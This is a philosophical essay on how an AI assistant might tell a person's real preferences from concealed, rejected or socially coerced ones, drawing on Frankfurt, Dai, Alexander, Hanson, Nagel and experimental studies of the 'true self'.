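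If Holton is right, people may have some sense that an inclination deserves weight even when their principles condemn it. If Samuel had loved a man for years, he might keep saying that the relationship was wrong without ever quite believing it. An assistant could treat such doubts as evidence, but not as proof. Ruth also has doubts when she reads a hostile article late at night and it seems to make some fair points.

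### How deep an attitude goes

Arpaly and Schroeder reject theories that identify a person's "real self" with their reflective judgments or second-order desires. In their "whole self" theory, the praise or blame someone deserves for an action depends on how well the attitudes behind it are integrated into their whole personality. An attitude is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep attitudes. Reflective approval has no special standing, so Ruth's disapproval of her hostility is one more attitude, which may be deep or shallow.

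This fits Daniel's case well. His private opinion is connected to whom he loves and how he lives, whereas he professes disapproval at work to keep his job.

The theory's result for Ruth depends on facts about her life. Suppose her hostility lasts a few seconds after certain news stories, while her goodwill has shaped her friendships and her votes for thirty years. The goodwill is deeper, so the theory gives the same result as Frankfurt's. Suppose instead that she has been hostile since childhood, and that this affects whom she trusts, where she would buy a house and which job applicants seem promising to her, while her goodwill amounts to some sincere remarks and a yearly donation. Then the hostility is more fully hers, however much she regrets it. If both attitudes are deep, they conflict, and whatever she does will reflect only part of her.

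The second of these descriptions is uncomfortable, but Arpaly and Schroeder are asking what an action reveals about the person who did it. If Ruth turned down an immigrant for a job out of deep hostility, they could blame her more than if she had acted on a passing impulse. But the depth of an attitude can make someone more responsible for acting on it without giving an assistant, or anyone else, a reason to help them do so.

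Huck's case is no defense of Ruth's hostility, even though he also concealed and disowned a deep inclination. Huck earns praise because his loyalty responds to good moral reasons, and her hostility doesn't. But a system that used this difference would first need a way to tell which inclination is morally better. If it had learned morality from the newspapers and sermons of Huck's Missouri, it would have classified his loyalty as a moral flaw.

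Depth is also hard to measure from the record an assistant has. Ruth may click on hostile articles every day because her news feed shows them every day. Her goodwill may show only when a neighbour needs help, which happens twice a year and isn't recorded online.

### Whether coercion can invert a preference

Daniel's employer makes him lie about what he thinks. Samuel's congregation may have gone further, through what some call preference inversion, in which coercion leads people to profess the opposite of what they wanted and eventually to believe what they profess.

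In a community that punishes any sign of sexual desire, constantly hiding a strong desire is difficult, and turning against it may be easier. A person who turns against the desire will sincerely call it wicked and experience it as a temptation from outside. Some people who grew up learning that sex was dirty report that it still felt dirty after they married, when their community approved of it. If they had learned only to wait for marriage, the aversion should have ended when they married.

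The theory also tries to explain why such rules last. A group in which everyone was celibate would die out, so a group that ranks celibacy above sex survives only because most of its members fall short. Their guilt about this makes them depend on the group's approval. One objection is that most religions encourage marriage and religious people tend to have many children. Defenders can accept this, because their claim is about which desires a group treats as shameful, and people with large families can still be ashamed of their sexual desires.

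According to this argument, someone whose preferences have been inverted would, on reflection, want to satisfy the ones they had before. In Samuel's case, this goes further than Dworkin's and Christman's historical conditions, which could only weaken the authority of his disapproval. This argument gives that authority to his attraction instead.

The usual reply is that preferences formed before social influence may only be shallow or untrained. A small child wants sweets at every meal, and her parents stop her. As an adult, she may find large amounts of sugar unpleasant and be glad they stopped her. Her early preference came first because she knew less, which is no reason to think it was the real one. The same reply applies to Ruth if she was wary of foreigners as a small child and learned goodwill from teachers who punished rude remarks, because her hostility would then have come before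 the social pressure.

A better version of the theory defines a person's values as what they would still want on reflection if nobody had coerced them. This handles the case of the sweets, because the child would probably have learned moderation anyway, and it probably favours Ruth's goodwill. But everyone lives under some pressure, so someone has to decide which kinds count as coercion. A drinker might cut down because his father shouts at him, because his employer will dismiss him if he arrives drunk, or because a doctor tells him his liver is failing. The shouting seems coercive and the diagnosis informative, but the employer's warning is both a threat and true information about what drunk employees cost.

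Defenders of the theory suggest that a norm is more suspect if it leaves people in lasting conflict instead of helping them with their other goals, if breaking it leads to cycles of guilt and indulgence, or if the system needs most people to break it. Ruth's norm of goodwill does well on these tests, since it helps her get on with her neighbours and would work even better if everyone followed it. Samuel's does badly if he has spent decades fighting himself. But recovering alcoholics also struggle, lapse and feel guilty, and few people would say that their wish to stay sober is an inverted preference. And if Samuel had found celibate life satisfying, the same tests would count in the doctrine's favour.

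The idea therefore gives an assistant a reason to be less certain that Samuel's disapproval reflects his values. To conclude that his attraction reflects them instead, the assistant would have to predict what he would think after reflecting without coercion, which he has never done.

### An agent with two sets of values

Samuel knows that he is attracted to men, but the agent in Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) is unaware of what drives her. Dai meant this thought experiment as a test for anyone who proposes to extract people's preferences and make them consistent, as some plans for advanced AI require.

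The agent has an unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, which he calls the slave. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power for their own sake, and these terminal values are fixed. It can't act or speak, so it can only reward the conscious part with pleasure, punish it with pain, and edit the conscious part's terminal values. The conscious part controls everything the agent says and does. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want, and it doesn't know that its values are being edited.

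In an invented example, the unconscious part of a mathematician, Nadia, finds that she can win status through mathematics, so it gives her conscious part a passion for number theory. She says that she loves the subject for its own sake, and as far as she knows, this is true. Ten years later, she can gain more status in public life, so her unconscious part edits her values again. She thinks she has suddenly realised that mathematics is a waste of time and that she should fight poverty. If she becomes powerful, her concern for the poor may fade too, because it has served its purpose. Dai suggests that this is how people can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and then be corrupted by it.

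Dai asks whose preferences a system should extract, and considers three answers.

If Nadia's values are those of the agent as a whole, then status and power are her true terminal values. Number theory is a means to them, much as a subroutine's task is a means to the purpose of the whole program. But only one of her parts is conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part is also in charge from day to day and could escape the unconscious part's control. If Nadia built a powerful altruistic AI and switched it on before her values changed again, her unconscious part couldn't stop it.

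Following only the conscious part respects what Nadia sincerely says, but the result depends on when the system asks. At thirty she would want it to prove theorems, and at forty to distribute mosquito nets. This element of chance seems wrong to Dai. One reply is that people often fully value something they came to by chance, as when they fall in love with someone they happened to meet. That seems right about Nadia's commitment at any one time, but it doesn't help a system that has to act for her over several decades.

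Dai attributed the idea of a compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts of the mind to the economist Robin Hanson, but said he didn't understand the reasons for it. Hanson replied that the editing is slow and imprecise, and that the conscious part can't predict the changes. Both parts could gain if the conscious part's values were closer to the unconscious part's, because they would need less editing. Nadia, for example, might settle on work that is useful and also brings recognition. But hypocrisy helps people win allies, so if Nadia openly wanted recognition, she might get less of it. Dai then asked whether the conscious part would owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely. Hanson said this was hard to imagine without redesigning the human mind, so he didn't say what a system capable of it should do.

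The choice between these answers matters only if the unconscious part has preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that people have no hidden master with coherent goals, only leftover influences from evolution that often make little sense in modern life. Dai replied that the master represents unconscious parts of the mind, not evolution. But the model still depends on those parts having stable preferences. If they are only habits and reflexes, they have no values for a system to extract or for the conscious part to compromise with.

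### Alexander and Hanson on the unconscious side

Dai mentions that the blogger Scott Alexander had already defended the conscious side. Alexander was writing about people who act against what they say they want, such as drinkers who say they want to stop but don't. The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested that many of them simply prefer to drink. A man who loses his family to alcohol gets some sympathy if he says he was a fool, but none if he says he likes whiskey better than his wife and children.

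*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (Alexander, 2009) discusses a man who says he wants to stop drinking but keeps drinking. According to what Alexander calls the Cynic's Theory, the man really wants to drink and says otherwise to impress people. According to the rival Naive Theory, he really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. Alexander thinks the drinker usually believes what he says. As evidence, he says he has tried methods for overcoming procrastination without telling anyone, so he couldn't have been trying to impress people. In that case, he argues, the two theories describe the same facts. The man's conscious mind determines what he says, his unconscious mind determines what he does, and the only disagreement is about which preference to call real.

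Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can be rational, can be informed by moral considerations, and has experiences. Hanson objected that this was a remarkably quick argument for such a large conclusion. He also corrected Alexander's account of his view, saying that he had never called the unconscious right and the conscious mind wrong, and that he was arguing for peace between them.

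Alexander then compared his other unconscious urges to his obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes him uncomfortable unless he closes a door eighty-two times. He sees no reason to respect that demand, and the other urges seemed to him much the same. They make him avoid supposedly haunted houses although he doesn't believe in ghosts, and care more about one photogenic American than about a starving Ethiopian. Hanson answered that Alexander was using his conscious mind to defend his conscious mind. To show that it is more rational than the unconscious mind, he would need to compare the records of both, not just list the unconscious mind's mistakes. Alexander said that by this standard he couldn't claim to know better than a creationist either, since all his opinions come from his conscious mind.

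Hanson's demand for a comparison seems fair, and Alexander's later work makes it harder to meet. Discussing *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), which expanded Dai's model, Alexander predicted that people's conscious reasons would match their decisions only loosely and would often be made up afterwards to justify them. If so, the conscious mind isn't obviously the more reliable judge of what someone should do.

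In 2011 Alexander gave another defence of his position. He argued that one should negotiate only with things that can keep a bargain, and that the unconscious can't. A town might do well to let small wildfires burn to prevent large ones, but it would do so because of how fires behave, not to be fair to them. He also offered a way to tell an urge from a preference. Someone on a diet who sees a biscuit may want to eat it, but would press a button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would refuse to press a button that removed his ambition, because then he would never become one.

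The test has exceptions. Addicts can be inventive about getting drugs, so their craving directs their plans much as a preference would, and some procrastinators avoid advice on how to stop because they fear it will work. More importantly, the button tests whether a person wants to keep a desire, so it is another form of the test for second-order desires. Ruth would remove her hostility and Daniel would keep his private opinion, which seem like the right results. But Samuel would remove his attraction to men, and Huck might well have removed his sympathy for Jim in the moment of relief when he decided to report him.

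Hanson's best evidence is about when people follow their ideals. *Toward Honest Ideals* cites an experiment in which thoughts of romance made women more helpful in public but not in private. Hanson argues that people generally act on their ideals more when doing so takes little sacrifice, when others can see them, and when those watching matter to them. If a company supported environmental causes only when this improved its image, people would call it public relations. Hanson is tempted to say the same of individuals, and in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. He thinks people who are honest about this will more often admit to low motives than start living up to high ones.

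This pattern is evidence that people's lapses aren't random. It doesn't show which motive is the person's value, for the same reason that Ruth's ratings didn't. Someone who is more generous when others are watching might be performing, or might rely on being watched to do what they believe in, like the smoker who tells friends about quitting. The comparison with a company also assumes its conclusion. We call a company's ideals public relations because we already know that the company exists to make a profit, but nobody has established that a person exists to gain status.

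### What people hide and what they do not know

Dai, Alexander and Hanson mostly discuss people who sincerely say what they believe they want. Daniel, Ruth, Omar and Samuel all know about the inclinations they conceal, so the arguments imply something different in their cases.

Alexander's preference for the conscious mind supports counting Daniel's hidden opinion as one of his values, because Daniel holds it consciously and can defend it. Alexander's claim that the cynical and naive theories are equivalent doesn't apply to Daniel, because it requires the conscious mind to believe what it says, and Daniel knows that he is lying. Caplan's drinker would be in the same position if he admitted to himself that he preferred whiskey.

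Ruth's case is harder for Alexander than it looks. He dismisses unconscious urges partly because nobody experiences them, but she experiences her hostility vividly. He is left with his claim that her considered judgment is more rational and more moral than the urge, which is close to Watson's reason for siding with the judgment. Hanson's proposed compromise also looks worse when the person is conscious of both the judgment and the urge. Ruth has already considered her hostility and rejected it, so an assistant that still sought a compromise would be overruling her.

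Arpaly and Schroeder's theory applies whether or not a person is aware of an attitude, because an attitude's depth doesn't depend on awareness. Preference inversion can involve both awareness and a lack of it. Samuel, for example, deliberately conceals his attraction, but he may not realise how much fear contributed to his disapproval of it.

Dai's model fits the manager who sincerely believes that she welcomes criticism but sidelines everyone who offers it. She isn't keeping a secret, so if a system infers from her behaviour that she wants status, she can't confirm the inference by looking inward, whereas Daniel could confirm an inference about his opinion in one sentence if it were safe for him to answer.

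## Experiments on which side of a conflict people call the true self

Samuel's conflict resembles that of a real person, Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a "cure" for their sexual orientation. Pierpont was himself attracted to men, thought this sinful and fought it constantly. In 2011 Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who uses psychological experiments to study philosophical questions, asked in The New York Times which side of this conflict was Pierpont's true self.

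According to a post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, most members of the public say that Pierpont's desires show who he is and that his church taught him to repress them. Most philosophers who write about the subject favour the convictions he endorses. Knobe thought that neither answer describes how people ordinarily use the idea of a true self. He suspected that they apply it to whichever side they think makes for a better life. If so, their answer about Pierpont would depend mainly on what they think of homosexuality.

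### Three studies of the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this suspicion. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse (a man becomes a deadbeat father), and some neutral (a switch between a Mac and a PC). Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self, his surface self or neither. They attributed improvements to the true self more often than they did deteriorations, by about half a standard deviation.

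The second study, with 201 participants, described people who had changed in ways that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently. Four changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to a belief in equality. Participants rated how far the true self of the person who changed had emerged. Both liberals and conservatives gave higher ratings to changes that fitted their own politics, but the effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in ratings.

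The third study, which Knobe describes in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, came closest to Pierpont's situation. Each participant read one of two stories about a man named Mark. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who preaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in resisting it, but he is attracted to men. In the other, he is a secular humanist who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaches people in overcoming prejudice, but he feels disgust towards gay people. Participants then said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

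Most liberals said the humanist's belief was part of his true self and the evangelical's was not. Conservatives tended to say the reverse. Both groups placed the true self in Mark's belief when they agreed with it and in his feelings when they didn't, so neither group consistently sided with reflection or feeling.

The evangelical Mark has Samuel's conflict, and the humanist Mark has one much like Ruth's. A liberal observer would therefore probably say that Samuel's attraction and Ruth's goodwill express their true selves, although each of them rejects the feeling. This would explain why Frankfurt's theory is harder to accept for Samuel. Unlike Samuel and Ruth, both Marks openly describe their feelings as a personal struggle. The study is about desires that people reject, and it doesn't show whether observers would judge differently if Mark had kept his feelings secret.

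### What held up in the replication

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans and found both main effects again. The paper was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the third study, partly because it dealt with religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject.

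In the first study, each participant judged four improvements, four deteriorations and four neutral changes. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the improvements to the true self, 2.14 of the deteriorations and 1.46 of the neutral changes. Participants therefore saw the true self in improvements more often than in deteriorations, though they still saw it in more than half of the deteriorations. The effect was about half as large as in the original study and did not hold in every story. In a story about a boss, 59 per cent of participants attributed the change to his true self when he changed for the worse, but only 44 per cent when he changed for the better.

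The political effect was much larger than in the original. It accounted for about 35 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 4 per cent. These are the average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far the person's true self had emerged:

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
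| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

A change in the design may partly explain the increase. Participants in the original study had to choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", which removed people with weaker loyalties from the two main groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and Feldman found almost the same effect when they placed all 803 participants on a scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal.

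Lee and Feldman kept the original wording but point out a weakness in it. The question in the first study described the surface self as "the things that this person learned from society or others". Anyone who accepts that description has a reason to assign Samuel's doctrine to the surface self, and Ruth's goodwill too if she learned it at school, regardless of their opinion of either. The political study didn't use this description, so the wording can't account for its result. Some participants also complained that the stories didn't explain why the person had changed, which an observer would normally want to know.

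### When people trust the head and when they trust the gut

Earlier research disagreed about whether people think careful thought or gut instinct reveals what someone really wants. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* argues that the answer depends on which one favours the option the observer thinks is good. The paper reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults.

In the first experiment, about 1,200 people considered someone whose head and gut disagreed about whether to do something. They rated how much the person truly preferred to do it, on a scale with 4 as the midpoint. The average rating was 3.98 for harmless actions, such as buying a sandwich, and 2.63 for wrong ones, such as stealing a sandwich. Whether the head or the gut favoured the action mattered much less, with averages of 3.44 when the gut favoured it and 3.18 when the head did.

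Participants also said what revealed the person's real preference. When the gut favoured stealing the sandwich, 37 per cent pointed to the head and 25 per cent to the gut. When the head favoured stealing it, 15 per cent pointed to the head and 40 per cent to the gut. Most of the others cited what was right.

People don't seem to realise how much their moral views affect these answers. In a supplementary survey, the researchers asked 200 people what generally reveals a true preference in a moral decision. Of these, 56 per cent said gut instinct, 30 per cent said careful thought, and only 11.5 per cent said whatever is good or right. A rater who sides with Samuel's feelings might therefore sincerely explain that feelings reveal the true self better than doctrines do, and then explain in Ruth's case that considered judgments reveal it better than impulses do. Each explanation sounds like a theory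 of the self, so a designer who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the rater's own opinion of gay people or immigrants had determined the answer.

The second experiment compared political choices about abortion, immigration, climate change and gun control with neutral ones, such as whether to get a cat or a dog. Participants leaned more heavily towards the option that matched the person's gut feeling in the neutral choices than in the political ones. In the political choices, Democrats and Republicans each judged the person's real preference to be closer to their own side. On a seven-point scale where 7 was the Democratic option, Democrats placed it at 4.22 on average and Republicans at 3.86. This difference is small, and far from the complete reversal that Knobe describes for the two Marks. The scenarios concerned a person making up their mind about a policy, so observers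 may have had less reason to think that one side of the conflict was corrupt or repressed.

The other two experiments examined whether belief in a good true self causes people to attribute their own views to others. One described a voter torn between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The more Harris supporters believed that the voter was good deep down, the more they expected a vote for Harris. The corresponding pattern among Trump supporters was weaker and not statistically significant. These correlations could have other causes, such as feeling close to the voter, although the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how similar participants thought the voter was to them.

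The last experiment gives better evidence of a cause, because the researchers told some participants that a person who was undecided about abortion had a good true self and told others that the person had a bad one. Participants told that the true self was good placed the person's real preference closer to their own view (2.13 points away compared with 2.75, where 6 was the greatest possible distance). They were also more likely to think that the person had a real preference at all (66 per cent compared with 51).

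### The addict who wishes she wanted heroin

If observers use their own values to judge which side of a conflict is someone's true self, some familiar philosophical examples become less persuasive. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, considers Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Her true self, like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, seems to be on the side of abstaining. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that she rejects the craving.

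Knobe then reverses the case. Sandra now feels a visceral aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes the aversion would go away so that she could join them. According to Knobe, people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. He concludes that people's judgments in both versions depend on the fact that heroin is bad, and not on her second-order desire.

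Knobe suggests a third case to remove the influence of good and bad. Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about one subject but, whenever she thinks about it, concludes that she ought to study another. Knobe says that most people see her true self in her interest in the first subject. This fits the results for neutral choices in *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, where the gut had more influence on judgments of the true self. He speculates that philosophers may have connected the true self with reflection because the urges people reject in ordinary life are usually bad.

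In the reversed case, however, Sandra wants to want heroin because she wants to fit in. An observer could discount that wish because of the social pressure behind it, as Dworkin might, without relying on any view about heroin. A version in which she reached the same conclusion alone would remove that pressure. Knobe's argument weakens any defence of endorsement theories that appeals to how obvious the addict's case seems, but it does little against Watson, who gives a separate reason for following a person's judgment.

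Arpaly's side has the same difficulty. Anyone who believes slavery is wrong will probably see Huck's loyalty to Jim as his true self, whether or not her theory is correct, so the popularity of that reading is weak evidence for the theory.

### Judging oneself, other people and other cultures

A person like Ruth may judge her own conflict differently than a stranger would. In *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* (2024), Mata and Vaz asked 216 people for their attitudes to ten groups, including black people, gay people and terrorists. Participants answered once as fast as possible and once with unlimited time, then rated how authentic each answer was. For half of them, these answers were labelled as the most common answers from earlier participants.

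People who knew the answers were their own rated the slow ones as more authentic. People who thought the answers came from others saw no difference on average. So Ruth would probably say that her considered goodwill is her real attitude to immigrants. A stranger who saw both of her reactions might think neither was more real. People who label data for AI systems are usually judging other people's responses, as the stranger is.

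Observers' attitudes also affect whether they attribute an action to the person at all. In *When do circumstances excuse?*, Cullen found that highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to attribute a sexual encounter between two men to something other than the men themselves, such as stress. A rater with that prejudice could see clear evidence of Samuel's attraction and explain it as a result of stress.

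Studies from several countries suggest that the tendency to regard the true self as good is widespread. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reviews studies that found it among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as Americans, and even among misanthropes. Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that there is a self, still considered moral traits more central to a person than other psychological traits.

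People presumably differ in which desires they count as good. Strohminger and colleagues predict that cultures that disagree about morality will disagree in the same way about the true self. The best support described here for this prediction comes from liberals and conservatives within the United States. If it is right, most observers in a country that condemns homosexuality would say that Samuel's doctrine is the real Samuel, while most in a more tolerant country would say that his attraction is. A company that collected labels in both countries would get opposite answers about him.

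### What this means for anyone who has to pick the real preference

These experiments measured what observers say, and observers could all agree and still be wrong, so the results don't show whether Pierpont's convictions or his desires were his values. The observers' disagreement also doesn't show that the question has no answer, since people disagree about matters of fact too.

The Oxford post concludes that the ordinary idea of a true self is a poor guide to what a person is like. A person's true self might include features that nobody admires, such as racism or opportunism, and an idea that rules this out mainly reflects the observer's values. The post suggests that both sides of the conflict were truly Pierpont's, much as a shy person who longs for company really is shy and really wants company. On this view, an assistant should record both of Samuel's inclinations as his. It would still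 have to decide which to act on, but it would have to defend that decision as a moral judgment rather than as a discovery about who he is.

The findings give designers a reason to distrust both their own and their raters' sense of what a user really wants. In Lee and Feldman's data, the choice of raters could change the answer. Their sample contained almost twice as many liberals as conservatives, and across the whole sample, changes in a liberal direction scored 0.37 points higher than changes in a conservative direction. A designer might conclude from this that people's true selves lean liberal. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and nobody else, the gap would shrink to 0.08 points, and with conservatives alone, changes in a conservative direction would score 1.06 points higher.

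Language models learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings, so a model asked to pick someone's real preference may well have the same habit. This is an inference from experiments on human participants, but a designer could test it by giving a model the cases of the two Marks. A model that places the true self in the humanist's belief and in the evangelical's desire is probably following its own moral views, as the liberal participants did. A model that chooses the belief both times passes the test, but it may only be applying Watson's theory to everyone, including people like Samuel, for whom that theory is most in doubt.

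## When a curated self-presentation is itself a commitment

Omar has been hard to classify because looking for either the desire he endorses or his deepest desire means asking about his envy, and he may have no settled view of it. But he does want to keep quiet about it when he congratulates his friend, and he would do the same again. If that choice expresses something he values, a system that treats his silence as missing data will overlook that value while searching for another.

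Not every silence should be read this way. In *Two Types of Self-censorship*, Cook and Heilmann (2013) use "private self-censorship" for cases where people suppress their own attitudes and no public censor is involved. Their term covers someone who never mentions that she dislikes a colleague, whether she is following a workplace norm or her own sense of decency. Festenstein (2018), in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, finds it reductive to call silence out of decency self-censorship. He reserves the term for silences explained by a troubling power relationship, which he distinguishes from tact and from the caginess of people who are bargaining.

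Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, adds that people censor themselves only if they had a reasonable alternative to silence. Someone who risks a mild rebuke from friends is still free to choose, but someone who risks a ruined career isn't. By this standard Daniel's silence isn't voluntary, and all it shows about his values is that he wants to keep his job. Omar risks only an awkward conversation, so his silence is much more voluntary.

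### What everyone knows and nobody mentions

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended silences like Omar's in his 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure". According to D'Arcy's *Concealment And Exposure*, a review of Nagel's later book of the same name, the argument starts from how unruly people's inner lives are. Nobody could deal with other people for long if every impulse came out, so people present a self they can control and at least partly identify with.

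Nagel describes a critic at a cocktail party who meets an author whose latest book he has just reviewed badly. They talk, a little stiffly, about real estate. Both know about the review, and each knows that the other knows. But if either mentioned it, they would have to respond to it immediately, and they would probably fight. Nagel argues that acknowledging something has consequences that merely knowing it doesn't. Conventions of reticence let people leave disruptive feelings unacknowledged, and he lists envy, contempt, boredom and sexual desire among these.

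Nagel denies that this is dishonest, because everyone knows the conventions. When Omar writes "I'm so happy for you", his friend doesn't conclude that Omar has never felt a pang of envy. Flattery that the speaker wants the listener to believe is different, and Nagel thinks people rightly find it insulting. Daniel's case is different too, since what he professes to his manager protects him only because the manager believes it. Nagel's argument therefore doesn't change the fact that Daniel is lying, though the lie may be justified.

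Nagel concedes that polite conventions can deceive people who don't know them, such as children and outsiders. An assistant that took Omar's card literally would be deceived in the same way. If it understood the card and then remarked on the envy, it would be right about the envy but would force Omar to respond to something he had chosen to leave alone.

The convention has a drawback, though. *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* points out that politeness is largely a way of hiding information, which is why people distinguish someone's honest opinion from what they say to be polite. If Omar's friend wanted advice on whether to take the new job, good manners alone would serve his friend badly. Omar's silence is easy to defend because his friend doesn't need to know about the envy.

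### Self-presentation as part of dealing with other people

David Velleman (2001) gives self-presentation a more basic role in *The Genesis of Shame*, where he argues that people can talk, bargain or make friends only with someone whose behaviour they can interpret. To be interpretable, a person has to show others a reasonably coherent set of aims and then act on them, which means leaving many impulses unexpressed. Velleman doesn't consider this dishonest either, because someone who chooses not to scratch an itch in public isn't pretending not to have it.

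On his account, shame is the anxiety people feel when they lose control of how they present themselves. This explains why people can be ashamed of things they don't think are bad, such as being naked in front of strangers, and why a racist insult can shame someone who doesn't believe a word of it. The insult imposes a label on him, so he can no longer present himself as he had been doing.

Most philosophers explain shame as an injury to self-esteem. In *Two Notions of Shame*, Berkovski argues that neither of two readings of Velleman's theory is a credible alternative. But even if Berkovski is right about what shame is, people would still need some control over what they show in order to deal with each other.

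Velleman's argument doesn't establish that every self-presentation expresses a value, since a swindler also shows his victims a coherent set of aims. Ruth differs from the swindler because she wants her neighbours to rely on the goodwill she shows them, and she tries to act so that they can. Frankfurt's kind of endorsement needs no audience, so Ruth could reject her hostility in private, but her commitment to treat her neighbours well requires other people who can count on it.

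*Appearing Respectful* (1999) supports this view of her courtesy by arguing that manners have a moral function, so flouting them can be immoral as well as rude. If Ruth is polite to an immigrant neighbour on a day when she feels hostile, her politeness is part of treating him as she thinks she should, not just a cover for her real attitude.

Festenstein has an example of the opposite failure. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma Woodhouse jokes at the expense of the poor and talkative Miss Bates, and Mr Knightley tells her that she should have kept the joke to herself. Emma is soon mortified, and her usual restraint is a better guide to how she wants to treat Miss Bates. A system that favored unguarded remarks would wrongly give the joke extra weight because it was spontaneous. Festenstein also notes that Knightley appeals to Emma's higher social position. Rules of tact can reflect a social order,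 and if people follow them only because someone powerful imposes them, he thinks it makes sense to call the result self-censorship.

### Whether privacy mainly protects hypocrites

Someone who shares Hanson's suspicion of professed ideals can accept Nagel's description of these habits but reject his explanation. Nagel says that reticence prevents conflict, but many of those conflicts exist only because other social norms demand them. In another of his examples, from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie discovers her husband's affair and lets him see a broken bowl. He realizes that she knows, but they never discuss it. If the affair became public, people might expect her to leave him, and she doesn't want to. Nagel believes such conventions serve everyone's interests to some degree, which makes it puzzling that people keep up one set of norms that calls for a fight and another that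 helps them avoid it.

The sceptic argues that people want strict norms but don't want to be subject to them. A norm usually requires others to punish anyone who breaks it, and to disapprove of anyone who declines to punish. People can escape punishment if nobody can publicly prove what many privately know. Friends therefore avoid telling on each other, and then on anyone with powerful friends, until people are generally reluctant to expose anyone. Rivals can still leak a secret when it suits them, so people with few allies are punished most.

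This also gives skilled evaders a reason to push for stricter norms, and the most skilled have the most to gain. Suppose two people both break a rule that carries a penalty of 10. One is caught 10% of the time, for an average penalty of 1, and the other 60% of the time, for an average penalty of 6. Doubling the penalty raises these averages by 1 and 6. If speaking up for the tougher penalty gains each person 2 in reputation, the skilled evader ends up 1 better off and the clumsy one 4 worse off.

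Even a sceptic can grant that privacy does some good here by shielding people from norms that have become too harsh. It shields Daniel from a rule he thinks nobody should enforce.

Nagel's example of the critic and the author holds up best against this reply. The review is in print, so neither of them is evading anything, and the author would be hurt even if no norm required him to take offence. Maggie's case holds up in part. The sceptic explains better than Nagel does why she needs the bowl, but she uses it because she cares more about her marriage than about what onlookers expect of her, and that is surely a value.

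Two other examples count against the convention. At the same party, an academic discussing a recent publication with a candidate for a job in his department can't stop looking at her breasts. She has a career reason not to object, so her silence resembles Daniel's more than Omar's, and the convention protects the man at her expense. Nagel also thought it unjustified to challenge Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court over Anita Hill's allegations of sexual harassment, although he was sure they were true. Thomas denied them. The allegations concerned a man's treatment of a woman who worked for him, and a convention against mentioning such conduct mainly helps people with power. Gardner, in *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, says Nagel recognises that appeals to privacy have masked abuses.

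Keeping quiet about a feeling is much easier to defend than keeping quiet about something one has done to someone else. Nagel's most disputed claim is that liberals should leave private racism and other bigotry alone and concentrate on how people must treat each other. D'Arcy objects that this protects, among other things, a sexist employer's hostility towards the women who work for him. The objection is strong because an employer's attitudes usually affect his decisions. Ruth's silence is defensible as long as her hostility doesn't affect how she treats people. If it had led her to reject an immigrant's job application, she would be hiding a wrong by keeping quiet, however much she disliked the feeling.

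### Professing a standard before meeting it

Ruth professes goodwill she doesn't always feel, and some people would call that hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists several of philosophers' proposals about what is wrong with hypocrites: they deceive people, they aren't serious about morality, their judgments and actions don't match, or they disregard others' equal standing. Shea thinks all these proposals face serious objections. Ruth's judgments and actions certainly don't match, at least on the evenings when she reads the hostile website. Whether any of the other charges applies depends on what she does about the mismatch.

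Some people use the term "reformative hypocrisy", which comes from arguments about AI companies, for openly breaking a standard while working to have it apply to everyone, oneself included. Suppose a company says that nobody should be allowed to build human-level AI without regulation, builds it anyway, and campaigns for the regulation. Its actions don't match its words, but if the campaign succeeds, the rules will bind the company too. A second company that said the same thing but dismissed regulation as hopeless would be equally honest, but it would weaken the norm. A company that builds the AI in secret, or calls for regulation while covertly undermining it, is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense.

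One could object that the company in the first example isn't a hypocrite, since people can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money in the meantime. The opposite worry is that reformative hypocrisy is easy to fake, because a company can campaign half-heartedly for years while it profits from the lack of rules. We can tell a sincere campaign from a fake one by whether the company accepts real costs to bring about a rule that would constrain it.

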